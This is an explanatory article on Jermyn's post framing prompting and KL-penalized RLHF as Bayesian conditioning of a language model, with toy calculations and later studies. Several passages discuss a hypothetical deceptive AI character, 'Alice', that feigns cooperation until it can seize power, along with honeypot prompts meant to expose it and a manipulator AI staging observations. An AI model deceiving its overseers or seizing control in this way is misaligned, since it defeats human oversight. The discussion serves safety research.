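# Jermyn's "Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning": prompting and fine-tuning as ways of conditioning a language model

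## What does the post claim, and why was it written?

*Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning* is a short post that Adam Jermyn published on 17 August 2022 on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two connected websites where researchers discuss AI safety. It is about two ways to steer a language model, the kind of program that underlies today's chatbots: writing it a prompt and training it further. Jermyn treats both as the same mathematical operation, conditioning a probability distribution, and compares their limits. He studied stars as a fellow at the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022 and then became an independent researcher in AI safety, according to the foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*. The Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* now lists him on the technical staff of the AI company Anthropic.

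The post is a set of notes with a few formulas and no experiments. LessWrong's author page *Adam Jermyn* lists it as a four-minute read.

### A language model as a distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next token well. The trained network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token in a text gives a probability for the whole text.

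That is why Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, ignoring for simplicity how it generates them token by token. Jermyn does the same. He writes π(x) for the probability of a sequence x and gives every sequence the same length N, the length of the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). Generating text means sampling, or drawing a sequence at random according to the probabilities given by π.

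An invented model with a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no", and a context window of two tokens is small enough to write out in full.

| Sequence x | π(x) | Given that the first token is "yes" | Given that the two tokens match |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| yes no | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| no yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| no no | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Conditioning on a fact c(x) about the sequence means removing every sequence for which the fact is false and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. For the remaining sequences, π(x | c) = π(x) / P(c), where P(c) is their total probability under π. Here P(c) is 0.5 for the condition on the first token and 0.4 for the condition that the tokens match. The remaining sequences keep their relative probabilities, so "yes yes" is three times as likely as "no no" both before and after conditioning on matching tokens.

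One can always sample from a conditioned distribution by brute force, drawing from π until a sample meets the condition c. This takes 1/P(c) draws on average, so two and a half for the matching tokens and a billion for a condition that one text in a billion meets. Jermyn's example of a case where this is impractical is text that opens with the factorization of a large composite number. Such texts exist and are easy to check, but someone who doesn't already know the factors could sample for a very long time without finding one.

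A prompt is a condition that fixes certain tokens. Jermyn's example is the condition that a text begins with "Mary had a little". An example from the table is the condition that the first token is "yes". No prompt can express the condition that the two tokens match, because that condition does not fix either token.

In fine-tuning, developers further adjust a pre-trained model's weights. In the version that Jermyn discusses, they use a reward, a number r(x) that scores each text, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Sometimes a programmer writes the scoring rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of texts, a second model learns to predict which text they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's distribution moves away from the pre-trained one. Korbak and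 colleagues showed that with this penalty, the ideal result of training is a Bayesian update of the pre-trained distribution. This result is Jermyn's basis for treating fine-tuning as conditioning.

Developers also fine-tune models on example texts without any reward, which Jermyn's post does not cover. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) covered it a few months later in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a long paper from the same line of work. They regard it as more or less a continuation of pre-training, useful for supplying more evidence than a context window can hold. They expect it to cause little trouble as long as the examples resemble ordinary training data, and their worries are mostly about fine-tuning with rewards.

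### Five claims and one argument

Jermyn opens and closes the post with the same five takeaways. In plain words:

1. Prompting and fine-tuning are both ways to condition a language model.
2. Prompts can impose only a narrow range of conditions.
3. Fine-tuning can in principle impose any condition that some text with non-zero probability under π satisfies. In practice some conditions would need an unrealistic number of samples.
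4. Even so, fine-tuning reaches more conditions in practice than prompting does.
5. Nobody understands how the conditions set by fine-tuning generalize, meaning how they affect text unlike the text that earned the reward. Jermyn thinks this "seems dangerous".

The first four claims imply that people who want to impose the complicated conditions that safety proposals call for will need some kind of fine-tuning, probably RLHF, because prompts are too narrow and fine-tuning is broader. The fifth claim concerns a problem with fine-tuning itself. For instance, a reward for cheerful text might produce a model that describes a kinder world or one that describes a world with laws against gloomy writing, and the reward alone doesn't determine which. Jermyn therefore wants researchers to study how fine-tuning generalizes, "because that's where a lot of the danger lies".

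The post's argument is weakest where it moves from the narrowness of prompts to the need for fine-tuning. Jermyn offers three conditions that he thinks no prompt can express: that people will rate the text as positive, that it never involves violence, and that it contains a valid chess game. A LessWrong commenter replied that a prompt can simply introduce a chess game. Jermyn gave up that example and named the absence of violence as his strongest. He also granted that filtering a model's output heavily enough can impose any condition, though he worried about efficiency.

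That concession makes part of the argument about compute. Filtering takes 1/P(c) draws on average for every text it yields, while fine-tuning takes extra compute only once, during training. The difference hardly matters for a mild condition, but it determines whether the method is usable for a rare one. A rare condition is also hard to train, though, because texts that meet it have to turn up during training too.

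The post's readers in August 2022 already had a safety proposal from Jermyn's earlier writing. The post itself doesn't describe one, in its three examples or elsewhere.

### The textbook from the year 4000

Earlier in 2022, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger posed a thought experiment about a language model that gives a good picture of the world and continues to do so under any condition. A prompt describes a character, Alice, whose answers look helpful and well-meaning. Hubinger asked whether imposing further conditions could reveal if Alice is deceiving her questioners. Jermyn answered in *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022).

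In Jermyn's example prompt, Alice introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher, alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Several different characters could have written that introduction. Alice might be sincere and able, a human who overrates herself, or a hostile AI that pretends to cooperate until it can seize power. Jermyn adds facts to the prompt to make the unwanted characters less likely. To rule out the overconfident human, he adds that Alice has solved 47 open problems and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. To expose the hostile AI, he describes worlds in which it could take control easily and profitably, and checks whether Alice does so. He calls these prompts honeypots. He does not think they are sufficient, because a patient enough Alice could nudge human culture in her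 direction over a million years without anyone noticing.

So he turned to a different plan, "patient research", which doesn't involve a superhuman Alice. The prompt describes a world that bans research on machine learning capabilities in 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, and humanity spends 2% of its income on the alignment problem. In 4000, researchers announce that they have solved the problem and produce a textbook with proofs. Others spend another century checking it, both with machines and by reading it. The prompt ends where the contents of the textbook should begin, and the language model generates them.

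If it worked, people today could get the results of two millennia of careful human research by running a program. Jermyn proposed sampling several such textbooks, from slightly different histories, and checking them against one another.

All of this depends on the assumption in Hubinger's question that the model is robust to conditioning, which Jermyn acknowledged near the end "does a lot of work here". He thought most of the exciting uses would be much less plausible without that robustness, or if the model cannot follow long stretches of history. Some readers doubted the premise, and one thought that treating language models as oracles that simulate whole worlds was science fiction even by LessWrong's standards.

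Another commenter raised a subtler difficulty. A world is very unlikely to avoid advanced AI for two thousand years, so perhaps the most likely explanation of such a record is that a deceptive AI took over long ago and is staging it for whoever reads the output. Jermyn was not persuaded and asked why that should be more likely than humans behaving oddly. James Lucassen, another participant in the project, quantified this worry in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). Suppose that a condition occurs naturally with probability x, and that a hidden manipulator, if there is one, would certainly bring it about. Imposing the condition then multiplies the odds of a manipulator by 1/x. If those odds start at 1 to 1,000 and x is 1 in 10,000, they end at 10 to 1 in favour of the manipulator.

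Lucassen assumes the manipulator is certain to stage that particular history, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If the chance is one in a hundred, the final odds fall to one to ten on the same figures. Even then, a stranger condition still shifts more weight to strange explanations of it, so the exact condition matters a great deal to anyone hoping to use such a textbook.

### From a perfect model to a real one

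Jermyn was one of several people working on this idea in the summer of 2022, many of them with Hubinger. A companion post of 18 July, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, credits the strategy to the pseudonymous writer janus and explains why it appealed to people worried about AI systems that pursue goals. Conditioning favors outcomes that are likely over outcomes that best achieve a goal. If the condition is that there are a lot of paperclips, the most likely text describes somebody buying them at a shop. A system built to maximize the number of paperclips might do something far worse.

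On 21 July Jermyn published a sequel, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, in which he dropped the assumption of a perfect model. He now supposed that people could condition only on events after the end of the training data. This ruled out changing events in the year 2000, so he considered more modest requests, such as the next five years of posts on the Alignment Forum, or research from a future in which the United States has banned the export of AI chip designs, delaying advanced AI by a few years.

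Both posts leave open how to get a condition into a model. Jermyn had been writing his conditions as passages of text, but a passage reporting a ban on machine learning is still only a sequence of tokens. The August post takes up this question. In May, Korbak and colleagues had published their Bayesian account of RLHF, which gave Jermyn a way to compare training and prompting on one scale. Lucassen's post followed on 1 September, and a day later janus published "Simulators", a widely read essay on language models as simulators.

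*Conditioning Predictive Models*, which Hubinger and colleagues finished and serialized on LessWrong in early 2023, gives the fullest statement of the proposal. It examines what people could safely do with a predictive model, which outputs what it expects to be observed in the world, given what it has been shown. The paper treats a language model as predicting the output of a kind of camera. This camera is the whole process by which events become text on the internet and then training data. A condition is something the camera observes, and the model infers which states of the world would explain it. For example, the condition might be that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one with data showing that he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

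Hubinger and colleagues consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get work out of AI systems, up to the level of the best that any human or group of humans could produce. They don't expect it to scale indefinitely beyond that level. By conditioning they mean any method that yields a condition on the pre-trained distribution, including prompts and fine-tuning, and they cite the August post when they call RLHF "a potentially very flexible way to condition models". A prompt tells the model that a particular sequence has been observed, while a reward lets developers ask for any sequence that meets a stated test. Hubinger and colleagues want conditions of this second, indirect kind, though they were far from sure that a model is still a predictive model after RLHF.

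## Which conditions can a prompt impose?

Jermyn defines a prompt as a condition that fixes the tokens at a chosen set S of positions in the text. For each position i in S, the token x_i must equal a specified token y_i, while all other positions stay free. The fixed positions don't have to come first, and one of his examples fixes the last three words as "happily ever after".

Jermyn sees two advantages in prompts, though both claims need qualifying: it is easy to sample text under any prompt, and "we sort of understand what prompts do".

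### Beginnings and endings

Sampling is easy when the prompt is the opening of the text, because a language model writes from left to right. Someone who wants a text that begins "Mary had a little" supplies those words and lets the model continue. The result is an exact sample from the conditioned distribution, and it takes no more computation than usual.

Endings are much harder to impose. To write a story that ends "happily ever after", the model would have to take that ending into account from the first word. This would mean multiplying the probability of each candidate token, at every step, by the chance that the ending eventually follows it, and then rescaling. The model doesn't provide that chance, and computing it exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

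The two-token model from the previous section shows the difference. Fixing the second token as "yes" leaves "yes yes" (0.3) and "no yes" (0.4), so the first token should be "yes" with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Without this condition, the model starts with "yes" 50% of the time, so sampling the first token normally and then appending "yes" gives the wrong distribution. Appending a fixed happy ending to a story in the same way could place it right after a massacre.

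Filtering gives the right distribution but discards every story that ends some other way. Other methods are approximate and estimate, as the text grows, how likely the ending still is. Jermyn's claim that sampling is easy therefore holds for openings, which are what most people mean by "prompt", but not for his general definition of a prompt.

### Exact and approximate conditions

Even if a prompt can fix tokens at the end of a text, it can express only some of the possible conditions. In the two-token model, each position can be "yes", "no" or free, which makes nine prompts. A condition can pick out any of the 15 non-empty sets of the four texts. The six conditions that no prompt can express include "the two tokens match" and "at least one token is yes". With three tokens, prompts can express 27 of the 255 conditions.

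The reader who objected to Jermyn's chess example proposed a prompt announcing a game that opens with the king's pawn, and asked whether Jermyn meant a difference of degree or of kind. Jermyn turned instead to the example of text without violence, and repeated that fine-tuning can impose some conditions that prompting can't impose without clever sampling or filtering.

The two were using different standards. Exact conditioning on the absence of violence removes every violent text and keeps the rest in their original proportions, so recipes remain as common relative to contracts. A prompt that introduces a gentle children's story will let some violence through, and it will mostly eliminate the recipes and contracts. The reader's chess prompt also lets some illegal moves through, but it is good enough for a person who wants a chess game, since that person seldom cares about preserving the proportions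 of everything else.

So the useful question is how close a prompt can come to a condition that it can't express exactly.

### Prompting a coin predictor

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, gave a partial answer. Working at Google DeepMind, they treat a pre-trained model as an ideal Bayesian predictor. Its training sequences come from many sources, which they call tasks. As it reads a sequence, the predictor estimates how probable each task is and averages the tasks' predictions using those probabilities as weights:

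ξ(x_n | x_<n) = ∫ P(x_n | x_<n, τ) P(τ | x_<n) dτ

Here τ is the task and x_<n is everything before position n. A prompt adds to the predictor's input, so it can change the weights on the tasks but not what the predictor has learned about each task.

An optimal prompt therefore exists whenever the target is a single task with some weight in pre-training. A long enough prompt will concentrate almost all of the weight on that task. Chess is plausibly such a task, since the internet has many chess games.

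Genewein and colleagues also identify two limits. A prompt may be unable to produce a mixture of tasks, even when pre-training included every task in the mixture. It also cannot produce a task that requires behavior unlike anything in the pre-training mixture. A coin whose bias never came up in training would not count as new, because the predictor can already handle coins of every bias. It is hard to tell what counts as new for the largest language models, because their pre-training distribution is known only implicitly.

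The limit on mixtures is easy to check by hand. Suppose a predictor has learned from coins whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, it predicts heads on the next flip with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). The target is an even mixture of two coins, with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Someone picks one of them at random and keeps flipping it.

On the first flip, the target probability of heads is 0.5, so the prompt must contain equal numbers of heads and tails. Suppose the first flip is heads. The 0.8 coin is then four times as likely as the 0.2 coin, and the target probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A predictor prompted with m heads and m tails gives another head a probability of (m + 2)/(2m + 3). This is at most 2/3, reached when m is zero, which is below 0.68, so no prompt can match the target probabilities on both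 flips.

| Heads in a row since the prompt | Target | No prompt | Prompt of three heads and three tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The shortfall on the second flip is tiny, but its cause applies to any run of flips. If the predictor's weights start out spread evenly across the biases, any run of flips leaves them with a single peak, which more flips only make narrower, while the target has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8.

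Genewein and colleagues found exceptions, most of which they call artificial. For example, if the predictor had been trained on only two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would favor neither coin. They also constructed a predictor that interprets its prompt as a program describing the mixture it should imitate. A large language model may be a little like this second predictor, since it was trained on a lot of text in which a description of a procedure comes before its results. We can describe the two coins to it in English, which we can't do with the coin predictor.

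The limit applies to a single fixed prompt, and there is a simple way round it. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, suggest combining several prompted predictors, each aimed at one coin. One can toss a fair coin outside the model, then use the prompt for the 0.2 coin if it lands heads and the prompt for the 0.8 coin if it lands tails.

This helps to explain why violence was Jermyn's better example. Text without violence includes recipes, contracts, love letters and much else. Typical prompts narrow such a mixture, so a prompt can easily pick out one nonviolent kind of text. Removing only the violence while keeping all the nonviolent kinds in proportion is much closer to the two-coin problem.

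### Do soft prompts count?

The same reader's second objection concerned soft prompts. A network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a sequence of such vectors placed before the input, which developers adjust by training and which need not match any real tokens. The reader cited research in which soft prompts matched fine-tuning on large models, and concluded that prompting's limits might reflect our skill at writing prompts. Jermyn answered that the method's usual name, prompt tuning, is misleading, because a soft prompt doesn't fix any token and comes from the same kind of training as fine-tuning. The reader replied that a soft prompt still enters the model the same way as an ordinary prompt, and asked how using vectors that don't match real tokens could impose a wholly different kind of condition.

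Genewein and colleagues ran experiments that are relevant to both sides. They trained two small networks, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and an older design called an LSTM, on sequences of 100 flips from coins of random bias. They then adapted each network to a target, using four kinds of prefix and five kinds of weight training. Every prefix in the main experiments had six entries. They used sequences of 50 flips for adaptation and 2,048 sequences of 200 flips for testing.

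The first target was a single coin with a 0.2 probability of heads. The researchers tried all 64 ordinary prompts of six flips, and none made either network predict as well as possible. A soft prompt of six vectors did so on both networks. The formula above suggests that short ordinary prompts fall short because each further flip changes the prediction too much. One head in eight flips gives exactly the right probability of 0.2, but another head raises it to 0.27. Nineteen heads in 98 flips also give 0.2, and another head raises it only to 0.208.

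For the two-coin mixture, no prefix of any kind reached the ideal, not even a longer soft prompt of 25 vectors. Training all the weights succeeded, and so did LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights and needs fewer computing resources. The researchers used LoRA only on the Transformer. These results fit Jermyn's claim that fine-tuning can impose more conditions than prompting, and support the reader's suspicion that soft prompts share some of the limits of ordinary ones.

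The researchers then tried soft prompts on untrained networks with random weights. The soft prompts barely affected the LSTM, but with them the Transformer came close to ideal predictions on the two-coin mixture, although its predictions quickly got worse beyond 50 flips. An untrained network has no learned distribution to condition, so the soft prompts weren't conditioning it in Jermyn's sense. His definition of a prompt excludes soft prompts, and this result is a good reason to distinguish the two. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to large language models, since the Transformer had a single attention layer and the whole study took less than six hours on one graphics processor.

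### The cost of finding a prompt

A suitable prompt may exist and still be hard to find. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied this for ordinary prompts made of real tokens. In their setting, a task is a finite list of questions with their correct answers, and one prompt must work for all of them. A prompt's length is "feasible" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the answers' length. They proved that finding the best prompt of feasible length is NP-hard. This means that a fast general method for it would also solve a large class of search problems for which most computer scientists think no fast method exists. Just deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer.

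They also proved that some tasks have no such prompt. For certain lists of questions, whatever the transformer and the limit on prompt length, there are answers that no prompt within the limit can bring out accurately enough. Short prompts fail partly because there are fewer of them than there are long answers, and partly because their influence fades as the answer goes on. Prompts much longer than the answer fail because they outweigh the question, so the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. A prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues show this only for particular transformers.

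These results concern the worst case. People find useful prompts every day, and a proof that some prompts are hard to find is little evidence that the ones they want are. But it does give reason to doubt that enough ingenuity would always find a prompt for a given condition.

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, reach a related limit by treating the prompt as a channel of limited capacity. In their example, a patient's pain can take any value from 0 to 1 but is reported on a ten-point scale. All values within the same tenth of the range produce the same report, so even a perfect model can do no better than guess the middle of that tenth, with a typical error of about 0.03. A more detailed report would reduce this error, but a larger model or more data would not. How much the limit matters in practice therefore depends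 on how much the user can put into words.

### An observation, not a fact

Jermyn describes a prompt as a request to predict the output of a text-generating process, given the values of certain tokens. On this account, how a prompt conditions the model is well understood, but the results depend on the pre-training distribution and can be surprising.

In an example from Wenliang and colleagues, a predictor has learned from an even mixture of coins that land heads with probability 0.2 and coins that land heads with probability 0.7. The aim is to make it imitate the 0.7 coin. The natural prompt is ten flips with seven heads, which favors the 0.7 coin by about 340 to 1. Ten heads in a row favor it by about 276,000 to 1, so the best prompt is all heads, even though the 0.7 coin would rarely produce it. That prompt makes sense only to someone who knows that the alternative was a 0.2 coin.

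They found the same pattern in a game with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. They trained predictors on records of players of varying skill and then prompted them to play well. The best prompts from an exhaustive search worked better than demonstrations by an expert, and needed only a quarter of the length for the same winnings. They also looked for the prompts that best helped the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 3 predict positive or negative film reviews. The best prompt didn't always express the sentiment of the reviews it was meant for, which supports Jermyn's qualifier "sort of".

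The more serious difficulty for the safety proposals is that a prompt can condition a model only on observations, which Hubinger and colleagues distinguish from facts. For example, a prompt can condition the model on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there. The camera would show the same thing if someone had taped a picture of the diamond over the lens.

Jermyn's prompt about Alice has this problem, since it fits a sincere, a deceptive or an overconfident author. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, he first tries to rule out the overconfident author by adding proofs of 132 theorems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of sincere, deceptive and overconfident authors start at 5 to 1 to 4, and that an overconfident author is a hundred times less likely than the others to produce the proofs. The odds become 5 to 1 to 0.04. The probability of an overconfident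 author falls from 40% to under 1%, but the probability of a deceptive one rises from 10% to about 17%, because a capable deceptive author can prove theorems as well as a capable sincere one.

His stronger version, in which outside checkers confirm Alice's solutions to open problems, introduces another gap. The prompt contains only a report that the proofs are correct, not the proofs themselves, so a powerful Alice might have manipulated the checkers. Jermyn proposes asking her for some of the proofs and checking them in the real world. That would settle whether she can do the mathematics, but her intentions would remain as uncertain as before.

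### Labels in the training text

If fixed tokens can't express a property, developers can create a token that stands for it. During pre-training they label each passage by whether it has the property, and later they put the label in the prompt. Korbak et al. did this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored each sentence or line of the training text and put a "good" marker before those above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker. This turned "text that people would rate highly" into a condition on an opening token, which is easy to sample from.

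A label can also record where a text came from. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to condition on an article appearing at the *New York Times*'s web address, which is better evidence of the source than the newspaper's name in a prompt. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a test of such labels. Prompting with English Wikipedia's address made even an ordinary model's output less toxic, and the effect was larger in a model trained on texts labeled with their addresses.

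In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on text that had a warning tag inserted throughout harmful passages. During generation, their search method discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The rate was about 8%, compared with about 30% for a model trained with the tags only during fine-tuning. The tags probably account for only part of the model's safety, because the full method also included rewritten harmful texts, examples of refusals and moral lessons, which alone cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

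The most ambitious version so far comes from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*. They start from the problem that an ordinary model has to infer a text's properties from its context. If the training data mix Wikipedia and Reddit, the model's prediction is

p(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_f p(x_t | x_<t, f) p(f | x_<t)

where f is the source. Whoever writes the context controls the last term, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can tip the model into writing like Reddit. If the developer supplies f directly, that term drops out.

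Castillo and colleagues therefore built a model with three billion parameters and a separate input for labels, which the text can't alter. Its 844 labels are derived from patterns in the internal activity of another language model. Each can mark a property as present or absent in the next stretch of text, so the labels can express conditions of the form "no violence". In tests, the model responded to steering more strongly than comparable open models did to prompts or to direct changes in their internal activity. It also kept following its labels under hostile prompts and soft prompts that defeated those other methods.

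However, labels have to be in place before training, and developers can't foresee every condition they will want. Castillo and colleagues tried to address this by translating a one-sentence description of a new property into a combination of existing labels. For properties new to the translator, its combinations had an average similarity of 0.41 to those fitted from examples, where 1 is a perfect match. Looking up the labels with the closest descriptions scored 0.03.

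A label is still an observation, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, and it can be faked or wrong. The "good" marker means that a scoring program rated the sentence highly. Nobody could have labelled the training text by whether its authors were secretly deceptive, and a deceptive Alice who writes just like a sincere one would get the same label.

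## When is fine-tuning the same as conditioning?

Fine-tuning with a reward requires only a way to score finished texts, not a label in the training text or a prompt that expresses the condition. Jermyn's claim that it amounts to conditioning rests on a short derivation from Korbak and colleagues. The derivation is exact, but it describes the ideal end point of one kind of training, and developers often stop before reaching that point or train differently.

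### The derivation

Let π be the pre-trained model and π' the model after training. The training objective is the average reward of texts drawn from π', minus a charge for moving away from π:

J(π') = Σ π'(x) r(x) − β KL(π', π)

The KL divergence in the last term is the average of log(π'(x)/π(x)) over texts drawn from π'. It is zero if the two models agree on every text and positive otherwise. Both terms are averages over the same texts, so they fit into a single sum:

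J(π') = −β Σ π'(x) log[ π'(x) / (π(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The values π(x)exp(r(x)/β) don't generally add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(x) = π(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π') = β log Z − β KL(π', π*)

Only the last term depends on π', and it is smallest when π' equals π*, so the best possible result of training is π*.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with π as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. Korbak and colleagues give a case in which the likelihood is a real probability. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is exactly the distribution of texts given that they are inoffensive. If β is 0.1, the likelihood is the probability of being inoffensive raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all approved the text. The probability of a text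 with a 90% chance of approval, relative to one with a 60% chance, then rises by a factor of about 58, compared with 1.5 for a single judge.

An invented model that writes kind, neutral and hostile texts shows the effect of β.

| Text | Reward | Pre-trained | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.9997 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.0003 |
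| Hostile | −1 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.0000 |

At β = 0.5, the untrained model scores −0.20 on the objective. A model that wrote only kind texts would get the full reward, but the KL penalty would lower its score to −0.15. The mixture in the table gets the maximum score, 0.16.

All kind texts have the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If a kind letter was three times as likely as a kind poem before training, it still is afterwards.

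### From a soft update to an exact condition

Conditioning on kindness would remove the neutral and hostile texts, while the update at β = 0.5 only makes the hostile ones rarer. Fine-tuning matches conditioning in the limit as β approaches zero, if every text that meets a condition c gets a reward of 1 and every other text gets 0. With this reward, training multiplies the odds of meeting the condition by exp(1/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the probability of texts that fail the condition goes to zero and the others keep their relative proportions, so the limit is exactly π(x | c).

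This works because the reward is the same for all acceptable texts. With a graded reward, such as the predicted human ratings in RLHF, lowering β eventually makes the model produce only the highest-scoring texts. It stops producing a text that scores 0.99 if another scores 1, even if the developer would have been happy with either.

Jermyn uses the formula to build a reward that imitates a prompt. The reward is λ for each position in S where the text has the required token, so each such token multiplies the text's probability by exp(λ/β) before normalization. For large λ, almost all the probability goes to texts that have the required token at every position in S. In the two-token model from the first section, if λ/β is 5, a reward for starting with "yes" raises the probability of that start from 50% to 99.3%. "Yes yes" and "yes no" keep their ratio of three to two. No prompt can express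 the condition that the two tokens are the same, but a reward of the same size for meeting it raises its probability from 40% to 99%.

The construction also allows conditioning on how a text ends, which is hard to do with an ordinary prompt. If training reached the optimum for the ending "happily ever after", the model would weight each token by how likely that ending is to follow.

Jermyn claims more broadly that fine-tuning can produce any change that doesn't expand the support of π, the set of texts with nonzero probability under π. This follows because, for any target distribution q within that support, the reward r(x) = β log(q(x)/π(x)) makes the formula return q. (Where q is zero, the reward is minus infinity, which a very large penalty approximates.) To impose a yes-or-no condition, a developer only needs a way to check whether a text meets it and doesn't need to know q.

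### Why rarity is the practical limit

Restricting to the support of π excludes almost nothing. LawrenceC, a commenter on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), pointed out that an ordinary language model gives every token a probability above zero. The exceptions come from rounding or from sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens. Otherwise, any text is possible, and the obstacle is how rarely the model produces it.

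Suppose that one sample in a million meets a condition. To raise its probability to 99%, training must multiply the odds by about 99 million, so the reward divided by β must be about 18.4. Ordinary settings, such as a reward of 1 and β = 0.054, achieve this. But training can only reward texts that have been sampled, and after 100,000 samples there is still a 90% chance that none meets the condition.

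A common training method shows the difficulty. The program draws a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an "advantage". *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) defines this as the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, and uses rewards of 0 and 1. If every answer in a group fails, every reward equals the average, and the group provides no information about which way to change the model.

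Jermyn's factorization example is an extreme case. It works best if the number is fixed in advance, since otherwise a writer could pick two primes and multiply them. The formula gives a valid π* under which every text opens with the right factors, but training may never sample a correct answer to reward. A number close to a factor gets no reward and gives little clue to where the factor is.

Other rare conditions can be met in stages. If one text in a hundred passes a first test, one in a hundred of those passes a second, and one in a hundred of those passes a third, then only one text in a million passes all three, but a developer who trains on each test in turn needs only about a hundred samples to find the first success at each stage. Jermyn allows for something similar when he writes that fine-tuning suits conditions that are easy to check and not too rare, either under π or after earlier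 conditioning, such as a prompt.

### Without the penalty

Without the KL penalty, the derivation fails. A model that maximizes average reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it in any way among texts that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues stress that a better reward or a better search wouldn't prevent this collapse, because preserving the rest of the distribution does nothing to raise the objective.

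In 2021, Khalifa and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. The model learned to mention Paris as often as it could, even though one mention earned the same reward as ten and countless different sentences would have earned it too.

The KL penalty works against this by acting as a second reward, β log(π(x)/π'(x)), which falls as a text becomes more common than it was in π. In the example of kind and hostile texts at β = 0.5, the two rewards add up to 0.16 for every text at the optimum, so making any text more common would gain nothing.

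Even so, a small β can remove most of the variety. Take two answers that π considers equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.1 the better answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.01 it becomes 22,000 times as likely. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise says that with the penalty, putting all the probability on the best answer is no longer optimal, but collapse is still possible depending on β. The resulting model is still a Bayesian update of π, though a very strong one.

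### Training that stops short

The loss of variety in reasoning models is harder to reconcile with the formula. Developers train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, so all correct answers usually get the same reward. The ideal update would therefore keep their relative probabilities the same. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 paper that starts from the objective with the KL penalty, describes models that converge on a few solutions and neglect other valid ones.

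For example, suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. It has one adjustable score for each of the three outcomes. Training without a penalty changes the scores in very small steps, in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Each correct method's score rises in proportion to how often the model already uses that method, so the model increasingly favors method A over method B.

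| Wrong answers | Methods A and B after reward training | Methods A and B after a Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 30% and 10% | 30% and 10% |
| 10% | 80% and 10% | 67.5% and 22.5% |
| 1% | 95% and 4% | 74% and 25% |

Both columns have the same accuracy in each row, but only the update keeps the methods at a ratio of three to one. A KL penalty would restore that ratio if training reached the optimum. With a small β, the penalty pulls only weakly toward it, and stopping training early leaves some of the imbalance.

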